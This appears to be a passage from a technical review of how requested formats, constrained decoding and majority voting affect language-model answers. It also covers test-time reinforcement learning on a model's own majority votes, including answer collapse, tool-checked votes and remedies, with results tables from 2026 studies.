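Asking for a format can also change the most common answer, even without constrained decoding. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, gave models 31 prompts with many acceptable answers. When the prompt was "Pick a word", 41% of the answers across all models were "serendipity", compared with 64% when the prompt also asked for JSON. Enforcing the schema had almost no further effect.

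Most of this change was between models. The variety within each model's answers fell only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.39 distinct answers per sample. Requesting JSON may therefore harm a vote among different models more than a vote among samples from one model. But it can still change a single model's most common answer. Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean when asked for a colour in ordinary chat, but always did in JSON. Since these prompts have no wrong answers, the results don't show whether such shifts make a vote less accurate.

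A short list of permitted values also makes chance agreement more likely. If a model guesses at random, five samples will all agree one time in 16 on a true-or-false field, but only one time in 10,000 on a field with ten permitted values. A program that uses agreement as a confidence score therefore needs a different threshold for each kind of field.

### Experiments that combine the two

To find out whether constrained decoding and voting work better together, researchers would need to run the same model four ways: one constrained output, one free output, a vote among constrained samples and a vote among free samples. The closest studies from 2026 each leave out at least one of these, so they can't show whether a constraint makes voting more or less useful.

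The most direct test is *Beam Search, Self-Consistency, and the Limits of Inference-Time Scaling* (Chermsirivatana and MacCormick, 2026). It compares a vote on query results with beam search, which returns the highest-scoring query it finds. The test used four Qwen2.5 models on 1,034 questions from Spider, with a grammar that restricted each query to valid SQL and to the tables and columns in the database.

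| Model | Greedy, free | Greedy, constrained | One constrained sample | Vote among 8, constrained | Beam search, 8 beams, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 13.5% | 13.9% | 11.3% | 24.8% | 24.5% |
| 1.5B | 32.6% | 35.1% | 29.9% | 45.0% | 50.5% |
| 3B | 47.7% | 44.5% | 44.1% | 51.3% | 56.2% |
| 7B | 64.3% | 60.0% | 60.1% | 64.0% | 65.4% |

Voting over constrained samples beat a single constrained sample for every model. But with the 7B model, a vote over eight constrained samples did no better than one unconstrained query. The grammar was incomplete and blocked ordinary SQL such as `IS NOT NULL`, and voting can't recover a query that the grammar blocks in every sample. Compared with unconstrained greedy decoding, the grammar corrected 28 of the 7B model's wrong answers and made 73 of its correct answers wrong.

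Some of the gain probably came from discarding queries that failed to run, not from the vote. Two samples raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 29.9% to 34.8%, even though two samples can only agree or tie in a vote.

Beam search was significantly better than voting in 11 of 16 comparisons and never significantly worse. By contrast, sampling had beaten beam search in Wang and colleagues' work on unconstrained reasoning. Chermsirivatana and MacCormick suggest that the grammar removes variety that a vote needs, but they did not measure variety or test voting without the grammar. They also ran each vote only once.

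Two other studies used voting on structured outputs without masking any tokens. *Structured Self-Consistency* (Xu, Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested two 7B models on planning tasks in a simulated home, with 338 examples per task. The method draws five samples at temperature 0.7, discards invalid ones, rewrites the rest in a standard form and votes on whole outputs. The table shows how often the plans achieved their goal.

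| Task | OpenPangu, greedy | OpenPangu, vote | Qwen2.5, greedy | Qwen2.5, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a sequence of actions | 14.4% | 32.6% | 32.5% | 35.7% |
| Divide a task into subgoals | 40.6% | 73.3% | 58.0% | 63.0% |

OpenPangu gained more, partly because it started with more format errors. In the action task, unreadable JSON fell from 8.9% to 0.7%, which can explain at most eight of the 18 points gained. The share of plans with missing steps rose from 51.8% to 58.5%. Xu and colleagues compared the method only with greedy decoding, so the separate effects of discarding and voting are unknown. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the prompts changed, and such a change could account for some of the improvement.

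Voting made the results worse in a study of messages between patients and clinicians. In *EPPC-OASIS*, Fodeh, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) trained models to label the purpose of each passage, such as giving information, with a code and a more specific sub-code, and to quote the words that supported the label. The vote kept a code and sub-code pair if it appeared in at least half the samples, then chose the quotation most similar on average to the others for that pair. The table shows F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B on 260 test examples. F1 combines the share of annotations found with the share that are right.

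| Method | Both codes right | Quotation right | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 75.5 | 82.9 | 60.6 |
| Vote | 74.8 | 70.0 | 53.6 |
| Labels from the vote, quotations mainly from greedy decoding | 75.0 | 82.9 | 60.4 |

The vote barely changed the codes but lowered the score for quotations by 13 points. One likely reason is that it kept only one quotation for each pair of codes, although the same pair can apply to several parts of a message. Mostly keeping the greedy quotations avoided the loss but did no better than greedy decoding alone.

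Fodeh and colleagues also tried constrained decoding in preliminary tests. It produced better-formed JSON but did not improve the extraction scores, so they left it out of the main experiments and never combined it with the vote.

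## What happens when a model is trained on its own majority answers?

A majority vote among samples improves one answer but leaves the model unchanged, so the next question needs just as many samples. Since at least 2022, researchers have also trained models on the majority answers, so that a single sample is more likely to match the answer a vote would have chosen. This training doesn't need correct answers written by people, but the model also learns from wrong votes, which can make it repeat the same mistakes more often.

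### The training loop

An early method trained the model to imitate its own solutions that gave the plurality answer. A later one uses reinforcement learning, in which training makes outputs more likely if they earn a reward. The reward usually depends on a known right answer. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used a vote instead. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without seeing the answers:

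1. Sample 64 solutions to a question.
2. Treat the plurality answer as the correct label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every solution with that answer and 0 to the others.
4. Update the model on 32 of the solutions, making those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
5. Repeat with the updated model, going through the whole set of questions 10 to 80 times.

The table shows how often a single answer was right before and after training.

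| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

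Better mathematical ability probably explains only part of these gains. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the 3,072-token limit. Training shortened these responses to 624 tokens and raised accuracy on the easiest problems to 71.2%. The untrained model may often have failed to finish or to state its answer clearly.

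### How a model can surpass its first votes

On AMC, a single answer from the trained Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B was over 20 points more accurate than a vote among 16 samples from the untrained model. Training must have done more than teach the model to repeat its first votes, because that could not have made a single answer more accurate than those votes.

This is possible because all the questions train the same model, and each round uses a new vote. Suppose a model often leaves out the last step of a calculation. On easier questions, most samples include the step, so the majority answer is right and training rewards those samples. The model then includes the step more often on harder questions, where most samples used to leave it out. Once enough of them include it, the majority answer on those questions is right too, and the next round trains on better labels.

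Zuo and colleagues also point out that many rewards are right even when the label is wrong. With Qwen2.5-Math 7B on AIME 2024, 37% of the first labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up 16.6% of them, so most wrong solutions didn't match the wrong label and correctly received no reward. But when the label is wrong, every rewarded solution is wrong too, so the 92% overstates the quality of the examples the model learns to imitate.

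### One question in the loop

In the earlier problem about Henry's bike trip, the right answer is 25 and a common wrong answer is 40. Suppose five of eight samples answer 40 and three answer 25. Then 40 wins the vote, so the average reward is 5/8 = 0.625. The table shows how far each sample's reward is from the average.

| Answer | Samples | Reward from the vote | Difference from average | Difference with the true label |
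|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (wrong) | 5 | 1 | +0.375 | −0.375 |
| 25 (right) | 3 | 0 | −0.625 | +0.625 |

Training makes the five wrong solutions more likely and the three right ones less likely, the opposite of what training on the true label would do. The next vote is then more likely to pick 40 again. The following table shows how likely that is for a vote among eight samples, with ties broken at random.

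| Probability that one sample answers 40 | Probability that the vote picks 40 |
|---|---|
| 62.5% | 76% |
| 70% | 87% |
| 80% | 97% |
| 90% | 99.7% |

At first, 25 still wins about one in four majority votes, and each win pushes the model back towards the right answer. Once 40 makes up 90% of the model's answers, 25 almost never wins. When all eight samples agree, every reward equals the average, so the question no longer affects training.

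### When right answers disappear

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through this process. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B on four mathematics tests. On the MATH-500 problems where Llama got worse or stayed wrong, the right answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none by the final third. The researchers call the period before the right answer disappears the correct-answer extinction window.

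The flip rate is the share of problems whose plurality answer changes from one training step to the next, and its collapse is a warning sign. Right answers made up 41.1% of Llama's samples on MATH-500 while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it collapsed. Developers can monitor the flip rate without knowing any right answers.

Overall, the models got worse on 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7% from scratch. Most of the harm was to the weakest model. On MATH-500, Llama got worse on 54% of problems, Qwen2.5 on 14% and Qwen3 on 0.8%.

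These counts make the training look worse than it was, because they leave out improvement on problems the model could already sometimes solve. Qwen3's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.9% to 89.1%, although only 0.4% of the problems counted as learned. Llama's figures also conflict, because an average loss of 63 points on 54% of the problems would lower overall accuracy by about 34 points, but the reported accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The study therefore supports the claim that right answers can disappear, but it is weaker evidence of how often this happens.

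### An early race between two answers

When two answers start close together, chance in the first few votes can decide which one the model settles on. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, derived the probability of each outcome. In the simplest case, the answer that starts in second place wins with probability

P(Y > g/s),

where Y is a standard normal variable, g is the initial gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, and s measures the random variation from the votes. The second answer wins 50% of the time if there is no gap, 31% if the gap is half of s and 16% if it equals s. Smaller training steps reduce s, which favours the initial leader, whether it is right or wrong.

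This formula predicted real training poorly, because changing the probability of one answer in a neural network also affects the others. Hwang and colleagues measured these effects before training and used them in a simulation. They tested it on ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, with three models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. The simulation predicted the outcomes more accurately than a statistical model fitted to those same outcomes.

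A question counted as settled when one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the runs that continued after this point, none of the 1,792 settled questions switched to another answer. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning, so the law may not hold for long solutions.

### Label errors that votes cannot reveal

A vote can give the wrong label because the samples were unlucky or because the model's most probable answer is wrong. More samples help only with the first problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to votes used as training labels.

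A close vote is a sign that another set of samples might give a different majority answer. A self-consistent error generally can't be detected without outside information, because a model can repeat it as steadily as a right answer. Wang and colleagues therefore address only the first problem, by updating the model more cautiously when the vote is close. Their method matched or beat the best of three rival methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test.

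They also reported accuracy at the end of training rather than the highest accuracy reached, so the results include late failures. Ordinary TTRL collapsed in three of the 30 combinations. On the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, it lowered Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%, while their method raised it to 45.3%.

### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that a wrong label does little harm if the model trains on many different questions at once, because each update combines the effects of the whole batch. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it.

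If wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel out, while the effects that correct labels share add up. With four times as many questions, the shared effect is four times as large, but the combined effect of the unrelated errors only doubles.

Wilson and colleagues compared updates based on votes with updates based on true labels, using the same samples from five models. After they corrected for chance differences between batches, the two kinds of update pointed in the same direction within the margin of error. In the first batch for Qwen3 4B, the plurality answer was wrong on 76 questions. Wilson and colleagues estimated that the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

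They then introduced errors into the true labels. Changing 30% of the labels at random left the direction of the update intact, but changing about the same share according to solution length turned it by more than 90 degrees, so that it worked slightly against the update from the true labels. The effect therefore depended more on whether the errors had something in common than on how many there were.

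Training on votes also helped with questions outside the training set. Of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, 66 had a wrong plurality answer before training. After 20 training steps, the plurality answer was right for 13 of those 66, about three times as many as drawing new samples without training would have corrected.

True labels still gave a better final model. On all of MATH-500, the accuracy of a vote among 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on votes, and to 84.5% after training on true labels. Each update from votes was close to the update true labels would have given, but small errors may have built up over many updates.

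### When each result holds

Wilson and colleagues' result applies best to a short run on many varied questions. They used 20 batches of 256 questions from a collection of about 29,000, so few questions, if any, appeared twice. Lin and colleagues trained repeatedly on small test sets, so a model could learn from a wrong label for the same question many times. Wilson and colleagues expect wrong labels to do more harm when questions repeat or when many questions share a misconception.

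Multiple-choice letters may create such shared errors. When Hwang and colleagues trained a model on 64 questions together, the answer that led at the start won 68% of the time, compared with 83% when they trained on each question alone. The model's overall preference for particular letters also shifted. A push towards B on one question may make B more likely on others, whereas a push towards a wrong number in one mathematics problem has little effect on the next. Majority votes are therefore probably safer as training labels when the answers are numbers than when they are letters.

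Long training can also reduce accuracy. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested several rewards that a model derives from its own outputs, and accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. When it fell depended more on the original model than on the training settings. Models trained on small datasets avoided this general collapse, even when all the first votes were wrong. This is compatible with Lin and colleagues' findings, because a model can settle on wrong answers to a few questions without losing its general ability.

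### Checking answers with tools

A tool can provide evidence that doesn't depend on how often the model gives an answer. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn each solution into a short Python program, then run the program and compare its result with the solution's answer. In their best setting, a solution counts as five votes if the two match and as one vote otherwise.

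In Henry's problem, suppose two of the three solutions that answer 25 pass the check and none of those that answer 40 do. Then 25 gets 11 votes and 40 gets 5, so training rewards the right answer. But the check must test the reasoning as well as the arithmetic. The wrong solution subtracts only the first 20 miles, and if a program copies this step, it also calculates 60 − 20 = 40 and the wrong answer passes.

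The table compares ordinary TTRL with the tool-checked version.

| Model | AIME 2024, vote only | AIME 2024, with tools | MATH-500, vote only | MATH-500, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 15.8% | 20.8% | 73.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3% | 17.1% | 61.6% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 36.4% | 40.0% | 88.4% | 89.5% |

The tool-checked version did better in all 15 combinations of model and test, though some differences were small compared with the variation between runs. With Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B on AIME, it scored 20.0% using 16 samples per question and 60% fewer tokens than ordinary TTRL used with 64 samples.

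For each of the three models in the table, fewer than 40% of the solutions that the checks approved were correct. Giving approved solutions extra votes still helped, but discarding every unapproved solution worked less well. A very weak checker could make the labels less stable than an ordinary vote would.

The gain was much larger on logic puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth, because a solver program can check the constraints exactly. A small Qwen model scored 52.1% before training, 48.6% after ordinary TTRL and 78.5% after training with the solver. This remedy works only for questions that a tool can check.

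A person can also supply the missing information. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that supplying true labels for selected questions where the majority vote was wrong substantially reduced collapse. A developer first has to find those questions. Hwang and colleagues suggest using their forecasts to find questions whose outcome is still open.

### Using the votes more carefully

*MS-TTRL* (2026) points out that most other remedies still rely on how often each answer appears. Lin and colleagues' method, TTRL-Guard, reduces rewards while the plurality answer keeps changing and gives a small reward to common minority answers. It also skips some updates on questions where one answer has become dominant after competing with others. In Henry's problem, the three solutions that reached 25 could earn a small reward instead of none.

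With Llama 3.2 3B on MATH-500, the method cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. Average accuracy across the four tests rose from 24.1% with ordinary TTRL to 29.2%. The method works best when the model initially solves about 30% to 70% of the problems. It can keep a minority answer available for longer, but it can't verify that the answer is right.

### What happens to the variety of samples

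Training a model on its own majority answers makes its samples more alike, so later voting improves accuracy less. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, this training raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 points for a single answer but only 2.6 points for a vote among 64 samples. The advantage of voting therefore shrank by about 21 points. Training on true labels also reduced that advantage, but by about 16 points.

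Some loss of variety is intended, since a single sample now often gives the answer that used to require a vote. The loss becomes harmful when samples agree on wrong answers. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, found that accuracy collapsed as the number of different answers fell, until the model gave the same answer to every question in a batch. Every vote is then unanimous and every sample earns the full reward, so the collapse can't be detected from the reward.

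Ye and colleagues' remedy still rewards common answers, but the updates change only the reasoning, not the answer tokens. This prevents the model from earning rewards simply by making one answer more likely everywhere. Across nine tests, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 43.3% with this method, 41.4% with ordinary votes and 43.9% with true labels. For methods that collapsed, they used scores from the best point in training, so the comparison understates the benefit of avoiding collapse.

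Preventing a loss of variety seems to be easier than reversing it. In experiments with 64 questions, *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) found that a collapsed model needed a stronger push towards varied answers to recover than an uncollapsed one needed to stay varied. More varied training questions may also help. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that training on less varied questions made a model's outputs more uniform, even when the rewards came from checked answers.

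Training on majority answers also rewards agreement among samples, so a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. A developer who uses agreement as a confidence score therefore has to measure the score's error rate again after this training.
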